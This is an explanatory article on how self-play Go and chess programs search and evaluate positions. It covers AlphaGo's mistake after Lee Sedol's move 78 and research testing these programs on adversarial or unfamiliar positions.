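# How strong game-playing AI systems handle unexpected moves and unfamiliar positions

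## How does a self-play program choose its moves and estimate its chance of winning?

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes two parts that most board-game programs combine: a search function, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, and an evaluation function, which scores how good a position is. Alan Turing proposed this design in 1952, and Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used it. Programmers wrote the older evaluation functions largely by hand. The strongest Go programs now learn theirs through self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself and learns from the results.

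The best known of these programs is DeepMind's AlphaGo. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, by four games to one. Lee's single win depended on a move that AlphaGo had rated as very unlikely to be played. AlphaGo's successors are much stronger, but some of them still lose badly when an opponent steers the game into unusual positions. Understanding how this can happen requires a little knowledge of Go and a fairly exact idea of how the programs work.

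### The game of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and the stones never move afterwards. Each player tries to hold more of the board than the opponent. Every point that a player occupies or surrounds at the end counts one, and White typically gets 7.5 extra points (the komi) for moving second. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes its stones.

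A group is alive, meaning permanently safe, if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, and the rules allow only one stone per turn. A group that cannot make two eyes is dead, even while its stones are still on the board, unless it can first capture some of the stones around it. When two groups without eyes enclose each other, the players fill each other's liberties in a capturing race, and the group with fewer liberties usually loses. In a race between large groups, an error of one liberty can turn a win into a loss. The game ends when both players pass. When the players are unequal, the weaker one may start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones.

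*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a Go player has about 250 legal moves to choose from each turn and that a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. No computer can follow every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, so a program has to pick a few moves to examine and judge positions long before the game is over.

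### Policy network and value network

DeepMind's team trained a neural network for each of these two jobs. The policy network takes the board as input and gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. This probability is called the move's prior because the program has it before any search. The value network takes the same board and returns a number from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A value v corresponds to a win probability of (1 + v)/2, so 0.4 means 70%. The program will actually win about 70% of such positions only if the value network is well calibrated.

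The policy network can play alone by choosing the move with the highest prior, but it is much weaker than the full program. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports the difference for AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 when it used search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

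### One cycle of tree search

The program searches using Monte Carlo tree search. The current position is the root of a tree, and each legal move is a branch leading to a new position with its own branches. For each move, the program stores the prior, a visit count and a running average of the values found beyond that move. Each visit is one pass through four steps: select, expand, evaluate and back up.

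In the select step the program starts at the root and takes the move with the highest score, then does the same for the other side in the resulting position, and so on down the tree until it comes to a position that it has not yet evaluated. The score of a move is

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found so far in the search after the move, from the viewpoint of the player who would make it. P is the move's prior, N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and n is the number of visits to this move. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which is a bonus for exploration. The bonus is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as n grows, so the choice eventually depends on Q.

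Expanding means adding the new position to the tree and storing a prior from the policy network for each of its legal moves. The value network then evaluates the position. Finally, the program backs this value up by returning along the path to the root, adding one visit to every move on the way and including the new value in each move's average, with the sign reversed for the other player. For example, if a move has nine visits and an average of 0.30, a tenth visit that returns −0.50 lowers the average to 0.22. A refutation that the search finds late therefore changes the average only a little at first. The average falls substantially once more visits follow the same line, which they will because the search also selects the opponent's best replies.

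After some hundreds or thousands of visits, the program plays the move with the most visits and uses the average value at the root as its estimate of its chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero also keeps the part of the tree below the move played and discards the rest. When the opponent plays a move that the search had hardly visited, the program has little of the tree to reuse and starts the next search almost from nothing.

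A low prior can greatly delay the search's first visit to a good move. The published notes on KataGo, an open-source Go program, show three positions in which an older network gave the correct move priors of 0.008%, 0.03% and 0.11%. Suppose the favoured move's score stays at 0.20 and an unvisited move starts with Q = 0, as in AlphaGo Zero. With c = 1.1, KataGo's published setting, a move with a prior of 1% gets its first visit when N reaches about 330. At 0.11%, the first visit comes at about 27,000, and at 0.008%, at more than five million. The bonus grows only with the square root of N, so a prior ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many visits. These figures depend on the assumed gap of 0.20 and shrink quickly if the favoured move starts to look bad. In theory, the search converges on perfect play as visits increase without limit, but a program in a real game stops long before that.

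### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and KataGo

Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it correctly predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. A copy of that network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training favoured the winning side's moves. It eventually beat the original network in more than 80% of games. The team then had this stronger network play itself and trained the value network to predict the winner from another 30 million positions, each from a different game. They used one position per game because a value network trained on complete human games had memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

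The finished program took its priors from the network that imitated humans, because the search played better with it than with the stronger network trained on wins. The team attributed this to people considering a varied set of promising moves, while training on wins concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo also evaluated each new position with a rollout, one quick game played to the end using a simple, fast policy, and gave the result the same weight as the value network's estimate.

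AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and the rollouts. One network with two outputs did the work of both earlier networks, and it started from random play. In every self-play position the program ran 1,600 visits and recorded π, the share of visits that each move received; when the game was over it added z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues then adjusted the network to make

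(z − v)² − Σ π log p

as small as possible, along with a small penalty on large network weights. The first term draws the predicted value v towards the actual result. The second draws the priors p towards the moves that the search preferred. Better priors and values make the next round of search stronger, and that search supplies better targets for the next round of training. After three days and 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

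KataGo follows the same scheme. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports a training run of 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, which took about a fiftieth of the computation used for ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method. Later KataGo networks had far more training, over 15,000 processor-days according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which also describes KataGo as the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

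Much of the saving came from training KataGo's network to predict not only who wins but also who will own each point at the end and by how many points the game will finish. Wu gives the example of a game lost by misjudging one corner. The result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership prediction shows a large error in that corner.

Most self-play Go programs maximise only their chance of winning, so a half-point win counts as much as a thirty-point win. KataGo's search adds a smaller reward for points, so that sensible moves still score better when the game looks won or lost. This reward levels off far from the margin KataGo currently expects. The predicted margin is a forecast of how the game would end under KataGo's own play, so it partly reflects the program's style. In a forum discussion, *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, KataGo's author observed that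 training runs differ slightly in how aggressively they play, and that over a game these differences add up to different score estimates.

### Three meanings of surprise

A surprise for such a program can be an opponent's move with a very low prior, a position unlike any in the training games, or an abrupt change in the win probability from one move to the next. These often occur together in accounts of famous games, but each can occur alone.

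Near the end of an ordinary game, two moves may be equally good. KataGo's selection rule tends to give the move with the higher prior slightly more than its share of visits, even if the search finds no difference in value, and repeated training can strengthen that preference. If the priors are 99% and 0.1% and the opponent plays the 0.1% move, the move is unexpected, but the position is routine and the win probability stays the same.

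A position can be unfamiliar without any low-prior move or jump in the estimated chance of winning, as in a game with nine handicap stones. In the training run that Wu describes, Black never received more than three free moves at the start, so the opening position of such a game lies outside the training games. Both players may then choose only moves with high priors. If the program puts Black's chance of winning at 99% from the beginning and Black wins without trouble, the estimate never jumps.

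The estimate can also jump during normal play. For example, a program might estimate its chance of winning at 75% during a common type of capturing race. The opponent then plays the move to which the policy network gave the highest prior. The new search starts one move later, follows the race to its end and finds that the program is a liberty short, so the estimate falls to 20%. The policy network had predicted the move and the training games contained many such races, but the previous search was too shallow.

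KataGo uses a related measure in training. It compares each position's priors with the visit shares after a full search, and the further apart they are, the more often the position appears in the training data. KataGo's notes list this "policy surprise weighting" among the larger improvements of its 2020 run. The method works only on errors that the search has corrected, because the measured surprise is close to zero when the priors and the search both miss a move.

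### Why self-play leaves gaps

The program trains only on positions reached by copies of itself, and those copies avoid moves they rate as bad. KataGo's notes describe how this can make an error persist. If the search consistently undervalues a tactic, the program seldom plays it. The recent games used as training data then contain nothing to contradict the low rating, and the tactic's prior falls towards zero.

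The value network has the same problem, but it is harder to see. For example, the network may rate a certain shape of group as safe when the group is in danger. The attacker in self-play uses the same network, so nothing in its evaluation favors an attack. The group survives, its owner often wins, and the result goes into the training data as another example of a safe group.

Designers have long known about this problem and add randomness to counter it. AlphaGo's policy network trained against randomly chosen past versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero replaced a quarter of each prior at the root with random noise and varied its first 30 moves. Noise alone may not be enough. In informal tests, Wu noticed that a good move raised by noise can get a poor evaluation on its first visit and then receive no more visits. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of further visits to any root move that has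 already had one. It also starts 5% of its games with highly unusual openings, plays another 5% with handicaps, and in 2.5% of positions tries an alternative move to generate examples of how to answer it. Wu said this was mainly to make KataGo useful for analysing amateur games, and he expected little effect on its strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reviews a different remedy tried by chess researchers, who restart self-play from archived positions so that games go beyond the usual openings.

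A network can still judge some positions well that were missing from its training, because networks generalise. KataGo trained on boards of up to 19×19 and still plays at a high level on boards with sides in the 20s and 30s. Formations that take several odd moves in a row to build are harder. If each of five such moves has an independent 1% chance of being played in self-play, the whole sequence turns up once in ten billion attempts, and KataGo's 19-day training run had 4.2 million games. An opponent who wants that formation can play the five moves deliberately.

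## What happened when Lee Sedol's move 78 surprised AlphaGo?

Lee Sedol had lost the first three games of his match against AlphaGo before they played the fourth in Seoul on 13 March 2016. According to Google's match page, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), the match used Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5 and no handicap, and each side had two hours of thinking time followed by three 60-second overtime periods. AlphaGo played Black and moved first, so Lee played the even-numbered moves.

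### The game

Lee used a strategy Go players call amashi. He took secure territory early, let AlphaGo build a large, loose framework, and meant to invade it late. Michael Redmond, an American professional who commentated on the match for DeepMind, said Lee had been trying this since game 2 without success (Garlock 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). For a long time it seemed to be failing again. AlphaGo dominated the top of the board, and several of Lee's stones there had no obvious way to live. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* puts AlphaGo's lead at roughly ten points, a large lead between players of this strength.

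Lee's move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones one space apart. He played it at L11, near the centre of the board. AlphaGo could have replied at L10, directly below the new stone, with an immediate threat to capture it. Instead it played K10, the exact centre. These coordinates come from *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum discussion in which amateur players, including Solomon, argued that L10 was the stronger reply.

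Domonoske's *After 3 Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* quotes Twitter posts about the game by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis first wrote that AlphaGo had made a mistake at move 79 and realised it only at about move 87. He then explained that by "realisation" he just meant the output of the value network, which "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87". He did not say how far it fell. The 70% may differ a little from the estimate that guided AlphaGo's play, because this version weighted the value network and rollouts equally.

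AlphaGo played moves 81, 83 and 85 between those two moves. If the value stayed high throughout, as the posts imply, AlphaGo searched the position on four turns in a row without finding the danger.

AlphaGo's play then became visibly worse. It made threats that Lee could easily answer and that made AlphaGo lose points or future options. It resigned after move 180. Lee had used all his main time and two of his overtime periods. He played for nearly two hours in the last one, with a minute for each move, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016).

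According to DW, Lee said afterwards that AlphaGo had more difficulty playing Black and responded badly to unexpected moves. Five games are too few to confirm either claim. AlphaGo played Black twice, winning game 2 and losing game 4. Lee asked to play Black in game 5, again began by taking territory, and lost.

### What a prior of 1 in 10,000 does to the search

After the match, Google wrote that move 78 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played". A contributor to the forum discussion remembered Hassabis giving the figure as less than 1 in 10,000 and guessed that it came from the policy network. The guess is very likely right, because AlphaGo took its priors from the network that imitated human players, so a move's prior was also an estimate of how often people would play it. About 280 points on the board were still empty. If the network had spread its probability evenly over them, each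 would have received about 0.36%, some 35 times the 0.01% reported for Lee's move.

That forecast was about strong players on an online server, not world champions, so the figure doesn't mean that Lee had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the wedge.

A prior this low can keep a move out of the search almost indefinitely, because an unvisited move's exploration bonus is only c · P · √N, with P the prior and N the visits to the position so far. Set c to 1 and suppose that the unvisited move starts 0.1 behind the leading move in average value, equivalent to five percentage points of win probability. Ignoring the leading move's own bonus, the search first tries the neglected move when

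P · √N > 0.1, or N > (0.1 / P)²

With a prior of 0.01, this takes about 100 visits. With a prior of 0.0001, it takes about 1,000,000.

These numbers are only illustrative and depend heavily on the assumptions. Halving the gap to 0.05 divides both visit counts by four. Raising c to 5 divides both by 25, to 4 and 40,000. Including the leading move's bonus raises them unevenly. If that move has a prior of 0.9 and nearly all the visits, 100 becomes about 250, while the million grows by only about 2%. The ratio between the two cases stays very large in all these variations.

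N also counts only the visits to the position in which Lee was about to move. While AlphaGo was choosing move 77, that position was one of many in its tree, so the whole search would have needed to be larger than N. AlphaGo may therefore have barely examined the wedge before Lee played it. But a low prior does not always keep the search from finding a move, since Google gives the same 1 in 10,000 figure for move 37 in game 2, which AlphaGo itself played.

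The first visit might not have helped much anyway. It would have sent the position after the wedge to the value network, which still favoured Black after Lee played the move. The search would have recorded a poor result for White and gone back to other moves.

The low prior cannot explain the whole loss. A prior affects only how the search divides its visits among moves not yet played. Once Lee played the wedge at move 78, the resulting position became the root of a new search, and all of AlphaGo's visits went to it. The move's prior no longer affected the search, yet AlphaGo chose the wrong reply, and the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning.

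An unexpected move leaves the program with little of its earlier search tree to reuse, and one forum contributor suggested that AlphaGo's analysis of the wedge was therefore much shallower than usual. Another replied with a chart of the thinking times, which showed that the surprise did not by itself trigger a longer search. AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on move 79 and took longer only at move 87, when its evaluation changed. The second contributor doubted that more time at move 79 would have helped, because AlphaGo had several further turns to find the problem and did not find it until move 87.

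Low priors may still have affected the search after move 78. That search had to divide its visits among Black's replies, including L10, and among White's continuations. If the policy network gave a very low prior to L10, or to the White move that refuted K10, the search would have given that move few visits, as in the worked example.

### Did the wedge actually work?

Go has no chance or hidden information, and a komi of 7.5 rules out draws, so with perfect play every position is a win for one side or the other. A player in a losing position can win only if the opponent makes a mistake. In game 4, either AlphaGo was winning before move 78 and lost by answering it badly, or the wedge worked against every reply and AlphaGo was already losing because of an earlier mistake. In the second case, its estimated 70% chance of winning was already wrong when Lee played the move.

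Professionals disagreed about the move on the day. According to a 13 March post in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), Gu Li, one of China's leading players, had called the wedge a divine move, but the commentators Kim Myungwan and Haylee could not find a way to make it work if Black answered correctly. Another participant had heard that Gu Li and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in China, both knew variations that favoured Lee. Solomon checked the relevant parts of their video commentaries and found that neither had discussed L10.

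Redmond called the wedge "really brilliant" right after the game. Garlock writes that by the next day Redmond had reviewed the game carefully and was convinced the move "didn't actually work". Redmond had gone through the key points with members of the DeepMind team on Sunday night and again over breakfast, and they were still trying to understand AlphaGo's mistake.

Analysis by later programs seems to support his view. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), from AI Sensei, which provides game reviews that use KataGo, states that KataGo would "keep a comfortable lead" after the wedge. Go Magic, which teaches Go, reports that Black was still winning comfortably and that the move objectively should not work. Neither is strong evidence alone, because neither page gives a win probability, a number of visits or the sequence of moves behind its conclusion.

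Redmond's judgement is better evidence. He is a professional of the highest rank, he studied the position at length, and he reached his view years before KataGo existed. Kim and Haylee had separately reached the same conclusion. Hassabis's first post is also consistent with it, since it places the mistake at move 79. AlphaGo was therefore probably still winning when Lee played the wedge. This is not proof, because strong programs can misjudge large fights too, and a single overlooked move could change the conclusion.

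If the verdict is right, the familiar account of the game needs to change. The policy network's low prior for move 78 was not necessarily an error, because a move that fails against the best reply deserves a low prior. The value of about 70% may also have been reasonable, or even too low, while AlphaGo could still choose between L10 and K10. It became badly wrong after K10, when the value network still rated Black as ahead in a position that Black had probably just spoiled. The account would then need to explain why AlphaGo chose K10 and why its next three searches, at moves 81, 83 and 85, did not reveal the damage.

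Lee still deserves credit for move 78, the wedge at L10. He was behind and needed a move that was hard to answer. An Younggil, a professional following the game, said he had not seen it. Solomon at first suggested that the wedge might be a bluff, but he withdrew this and called it the best move available and the one most likely to cause a mistake.

The older version of the story is still popular. Google DeepMind still describes the move as "God's Touch". When Hassabis and Lee met again in Seoul in April 2026, Hassabis presented move 78 as a symbol of human intuition and AlphaGo's move 37 as a symbol of machine creativity, according to The Korea Herald's *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown* (2026).

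### Why AlphaGo's evaluation stayed high

Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board during the match, discussed the mistake in a talk at Leiden University on 29 June 2016. According to notes on the recording in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum thread started by wineandgolover in 2016, Huang's slide listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. One was the horizon effect, with the answer too deep in the search tree. The other was a weakness of the value network due to too few similar positions in its training data.

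The horizon effect is an old problem in computer chess. A program can search only a limited number of moves ahead, and if the decisive event lies just beyond that limit, the program evaluates the position as if nothing were about to happen. On this explanation, AlphaGo's search stopped before the end of the fight. Each move played brought that end closer, until the search at move 87 reached it and AlphaGo's evaluation of its position fell sharply.

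If each side has three plausible moves at every turn, searching eight moves deeper means checking 3⁸, or 6,561, times as many variations. AlphaGo's search was more selective than this, but the work still grows very fast with depth, so a sequence far out of reach at move 79 could have come within reach by move 87.

Huang's other explanation is that the value network may have evaluated the positions wrongly. If very few of its training positions contained a fight of this kind, the network could have learned to evaluate such fights incorrectly, or learned nothing useful about them. A longer search would not necessarily help, because it would mostly average more wrong values from similar positions. The evaluation would change only once the search reached positions that the network evaluated correctly.

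The two explanations are complementary, because AlphaGo needed only its value network to recognise the danger halfway through the fight or its search to reach the end, where the network's errors about the middle would have mattered much less. Both explanations predict the sudden fall at move 87, so we cannot use the win-probability record to decide between them. A better test would be to give the same version of AlphaGo the position after move 79 and a hundred times as many visits. If the evaluation dropped, search depth was the main problem; if it stayed near 70%, the fault lay mostly in the value network.

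The rollouts may also have contributed, although Huang did not mention them on his slide. Tian (2016), in *A simple analysis of AlphaGo*, says their fast policy is about 1,000 times as fast as the policy network, but its moves are weaker. Such play is poorly suited to a fight in which only one order of moves works, because both sides in a rollout will usually miss it. The rollouts could then have reinforced the value network's mistake instead of correcting it.

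Huang also said that the newest version of AlphaGo played correctly after move 78. The writer of the notes understood that DeepMind had mostly achieved this with more training. This doesn't show which explanation was right, because more training improves the priors and the values together, and better priors let the search follow the important lines more deeply. A correct answer in one position also doesn't show that AlphaGo had no other errors of the same kind, which David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, later called delusions. DeepMind's programmers told reporters that they were not good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses themselves, Domonoske writes, so they valued a loss to a player like Lee.

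Game 5 is a useful comparison because AlphaGo again seemed to be in serious trouble. In September 2016 DeepMind published commentaries on all five games, with some of AlphaGo's assessments from during play (Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*). Fan Hui, the professional whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, wrote them with analysis by Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. *Renewal* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016), the commentary on game 5, describes how AlphaGo, playing White, had a chance to rescue a group but at move 58 made an exchange that let the whole group die. Spectators wondered whether it had blundered again.

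Fan checked the data and found that AlphaGo's win probability had hardly changed. It had been 56% at move 26 and was above 70% by move 68, after AlphaGo had used the dead stones to gain territory at the bottom of the board. It then rose to 76% at move 80, 84% at move 90 and 92% at move 144, and Lee eventually resigned. Fan and colleagues still thought AlphaGo might have missed a chance to settle the game at once, but they judged that White was by no means behind, and the rest of the game supports that judgment.

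In both games, AlphaGo's estimated win probability stayed steady after a move that looked like a serious mistake. The estimate was right in game 5 but wrong in game 4, and someone watching only the win probability could not have told the two cases apart at the time.

### AlphaGo's play when losing

In *Wishful Thinking*, Anders Kierulf, who wrote the Go program SmartGo, analyses AlphaGo's poor moves after move 78. He picks out moves 87 and 161 as threats that do not work. Lee could refute them easily, and playing them either lost points or removed possibilities that AlphaGo might have used later. Hassabis reported that the value network's output fell at move 87, so the strange play began at about the point when AlphaGo's evaluation first put it behind.

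AlphaGo played this way because it aimed only to maximise its chance of winning, so it had no reason to prefer a narrow loss to a heavy one. A human player five points behind may keep playing solid moves to avoid losing more, and wait for the opponent to make a mistake. Mile Gu, a professor at Nanyang Technological University quoted by 9to5Google after the game, gave a similar explanation, saying that when every reasonable move has a low chance of winning, AlphaGo turns to moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent finds the one correct reply.

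Kierulf adds a reason why the search can overrate such moves. Monte Carlo tree search averages over the replies it has tried, including the bad ones. Suppose that a quiet move gives AlphaGo a 10% chance of winning. A threat gives it 5% if the opponent answers and 90% if the opponent plays elsewhere. Against a competent opponent the threat is clearly worse, since the opponent will answer. But if the search spends a share s of its visits on replies that ignore the threat, the average for the threat is

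5% + 85% · s

This exceeds 10% once s is above about 6%. The program then chooses the threat, even though its search has found the refutation.

The error should shrink in a long search, because the opponent's correct answer gets a growing share of the visits and s falls. AlphaGo's searches were long, so averaging may not fully explain moves as bad as 87 and 161. The horizon effect could also have contributed to these mistakes. A threat and its answer put two more moves between the current position and the loss, which may be enough that the search no longer reaches the loss and the position after the exchange looks better than it is.

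Playing for an opponent's mistake can be reasonable. Lee's wedge was probably such a move, since it seems to have needed a wrong answer to succeed. The right answer to the wedge was hard enough to find that a professional watching the game missed it, whereas almost any serious player would see the answers to AlphaGo's threats. AlphaGo's search had no information about which mistakes Lee was likely to make. It counted replies that its own policy and rollouts produced, including some that Lee would never have chosen.

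Kierulf discusses two remedies. A program that is behind can play as if the komi were more favourable, adjusting it until the program appears to have a good chance of winning. It then plays sensible moves that would lose by only a few points, and it can still win if the opponent makes a mistake later. SmartGo does this, but Kierulf expected it to work poorly for AlphaGo, whose value network had learned to predict only the winner and not the size of the lead. He also suggested changing how the search treats threats. The opponent either answers a threat or doesn't, so the program should use the value of the opponent's best reply instead of an average over all replies. KataGo later addressed the same problem differently, by adding a small reward for points.

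## How well do the programs judge positions unlike those they trained on?

Aja Huang's second explanation for AlphaGo's mistake in game 4 was that the value network had trained on too few similar positions. One game cannot test this explanation, but researchers can choose positions themselves and look for errors without an opponent. It is hard to tell when a program stronger than any human is wrong. Researchers can, for example, change a position in a way that cannot affect the right answer and see whether the program's answer changes, or use positions whose right answer people have already worked out.

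Most of these tests date from 2022 and 2023, so their error rates apply to the networks of that time. The amount of search allowed also varied widely between tests, and it strongly affects the results.

### Extra stones on a Go board

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from 99 recorded games in which each player was a professional or a strong program. They added one or two stones that should make no difference, inside territory that one player already held. Adding one stone did not change whose turn it was, and when they added two, each colour received one.

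The team used KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner to find such stones automatically. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed the examiner's estimate of the win probability by at most ten percentage points. The tested program made an error if it chose a sound move on the original board but, on the altered board, chose a move that lowered the win probability by at least 50 percentage points. The extra stones might cause the examiner to misjudge the position too, so the team made it consider the move that had been best before the change.

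Without search, KataGo chose a losing move in at least one altered position from 70% of the games when one stone was added, and from 92% when up to two were added. With up to two added stones, the other three programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, did so in 96% or 97% of games. The value networks were even easier to mislead, and each program's network gave a win probability at least 50 percentage points wrong in 98% to 100% of the games.

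These percentages are shares of games, not positions, and a game counted if even one altered position caused an error. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average, and the attack on KataGo's choice of move tried about 128,000 of them per game. KataGo would make far fewer errors if someone added meaningless stones at random.

Search reduced the errors, but slowly. Lan and colleagues tested KataGo on positions from 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, adding up to two stones. With 25 visits per move, they found losing moves in all 19 games. With 50 visits, they found them in 13 games, or in four when they added only one stone. They point out that some programs are already superhuman with 50 visits. Serious play often uses many more, and these results do not show how many errors would remain then.

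In one of the 50-visit examples, Black could kill a group of white stones by playing at E1. After the team added two irrelevant stones, KataGo instead played at E11 to save four stones of its own. The prior for E1 had become too small for the search to find the move.

Three amateur players checked 100 of the errors. They quickly agreed that the extra stones were meaningless in 90 cases and, after some discussion, in the other ten. They recognised all the bad moves that the networks had chosen without search, but only 70% of those chosen with search, so some of the errors made with search were too subtle to count as beginners' blunders.

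The move history also contributed to the errors. These networks receive the recent moves as well as the current position, and in real games the last move usually shows where the fighting is. A meaningless stone makes the last move misleading. When Lan and colleagues presented a white move at E3 as the latest one in the example above, KataGo's network found E1 without any search. Averaging the network's priors over two move orders for the same board reduced the share of games with an error from 84% to 58% with one meaningless stone, but only from 100% to 89% with up to two.

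The method also worked in NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal. The team found errors by a self-play network in 10 of 20 games. A conventional search program could confirm these errors, even though it had lost all 1,000 of its games against the network.

### Chess positions that should have equal ratings

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's method. They used four checks that a chess beginner could verify:

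- Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no castling rights does not change who is winning.
- Swapping the two sides' pieces, along with the side to move, gives each player the other's chances.
- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- Playing the move that the program itself recommends should barely change it.

Leela searched each position with 400 visits. The table shows the share of positions where its evaluations differed by more than 5 or 25 percentage points of win probability, with a draw counted as half a win.

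| Check | Positions | Over 5 points | Over 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Rotation and reflection produced the most failures, and these checks also used the strangest positions, which had no pawns and four randomly placed pieces per side. The other three checks used middlegames from master play. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the difference, but the team also compared several versions of each pawnless board and recorded the largest disagreement, which gave Leela more chances to fail.

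Severe errors also occurred in ordinary positions. In one master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

More search made Leela more consistent. With a single visit, 3.2% of its recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 25 points, compared with 0.07% at 100 visits and 0.03% at 400. Increasing the visits eightfold, from 400 to 3,200, cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a change counted as a failure.

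Random sampling also finds fewer large disagreements than a deliberate search does. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the positions with the largest disagreements, then combines and alters them. At 1,600 visits, 0.05% of random pawnless positions produced a disagreement of more than 25 points, compared with 0.2% to 0.5% in three runs of the genetic algorithm.

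Fluri and colleagues ran the same checks on Stockfish 15.1, a chess program that uses a different kind of search. Its scores are not directly comparable with Leela's, but two versions of Stockfish can be compared with each other. To roughly match Leela's playing strength, the team had the version with a neural network search about 81,000 positions per evaluation and the version with a hand-written evaluation function search about 4.1 million. The hand-written version was more consistent because it searched more deeply. When the team limited it to 81,000 positions too, its rate of large rotation failures rose from 0.4% to 6.9%, compared with 1.8% for the neural version.

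Other tests of Stockfish had similar results. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study by Méndez and colleagues that found inconsistent evaluations in a set of more than 40,000 positions. Martin and colleagues then repeated the tests with deeper searches, positions from real games and different versions of Stockfish, and found it much more consistent. For each position, they found a search depth beyond which the differences disappeared.

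A program can pass these consistency checks and still be wrong, because it may give two equivalent positions the same incorrect evaluation.

### Blocked positions

Chess players have long known that strong programs can misjudge fortresses, positions in which one side has far more pieces but cannot break through, so the game is a draw. The Penrose positions, named after the mathematician Roger Penrose, are extreme examples. A wall of pawns shuts in most of the stronger side's pieces, and the weaker side can draw by moving its king back and forth on safe squares. A human player can see that the game will be drawn, but a value network can misjudge the position because it learned from games in which such a large advantage in pieces nearly always wins.

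In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues collected 53 fortresses and Penrose positions, and a smaller "Challenge set" of puzzles that require several correct moves in a row. They retrained AlphaZero in a quick configuration that played worse than the full one, and gave it a million visits per position. It solved about 4% of the fortresses and Penrose positions and 12% of the Challenge set.

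In the original Penrose position, the value network predicted a win for White, but after the search the program predicted a loss. The correct result is a draw if White moves the king to a white square. In another position, both of White's legal moves draw, and the search corrected the network's prediction of a win.

A search of a million visits may fail here because each new position looks much like the last, so the network is likely to misjudge it in the same way. Chess allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so the search may have to look up to 100 turns ahead to prove a draw.

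Zahavy and colleagues then started some of AlphaZero's self-play games from the test positions, without showing it the solutions. After this training, it solved 96% of the blocked positions and 76% of the Challenge set. The network could therefore represent the right answers, but it had failed to learn them because ordinary self-play almost never reached such positions.

To measure how far this learning carried over, the team split the blocked positions at random and trained AlphaZero on one part. It then solved 88% of the other part. When the team trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on the other, it scored only 12%. Training helped with positions similar to those AlphaZero had practiced on, but hardly at all with a different kind of blockade.

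The remaining failures on the Challenge set came largely from too little exploration. A puzzle with a long solution gives no reward until the program has found every move, so the program may never find the solution through self-play. Starting some games from positions partway through the solutions raised the score to 88%, and choosing moves more randomly in training raised it to 94%. AlphaZero solved all the blocked positions after the team also varied the counter for the 50-move draw.

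Zahavy and colleagues also tried an approach that, unlike these remedies, does not require anyone to know the difficult positions in advance. They trained a single network to act as a team of up to ten players, with an extra input specifying which player it was. One player was rewarded only for results. The others were also rewarded for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate, and this reward faded once they were different enough. The team played the same total number of training games as a single AlphaZero.

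In the full configuration, each player in the team searched a puzzle with 100 million visits, and a rule based on the players' evaluations picked one player's answer. The team's success rate was 9 percentage points higher than the best single player's on 200 hard puzzles collected by computer-chess enthusiasts, and about 2 points higher on some 500 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. It was no higher on the Challenge set and slightly lower, within the margin of error, on the blocked positions. When the rule picked a wrong answer, another player had often found the solution.

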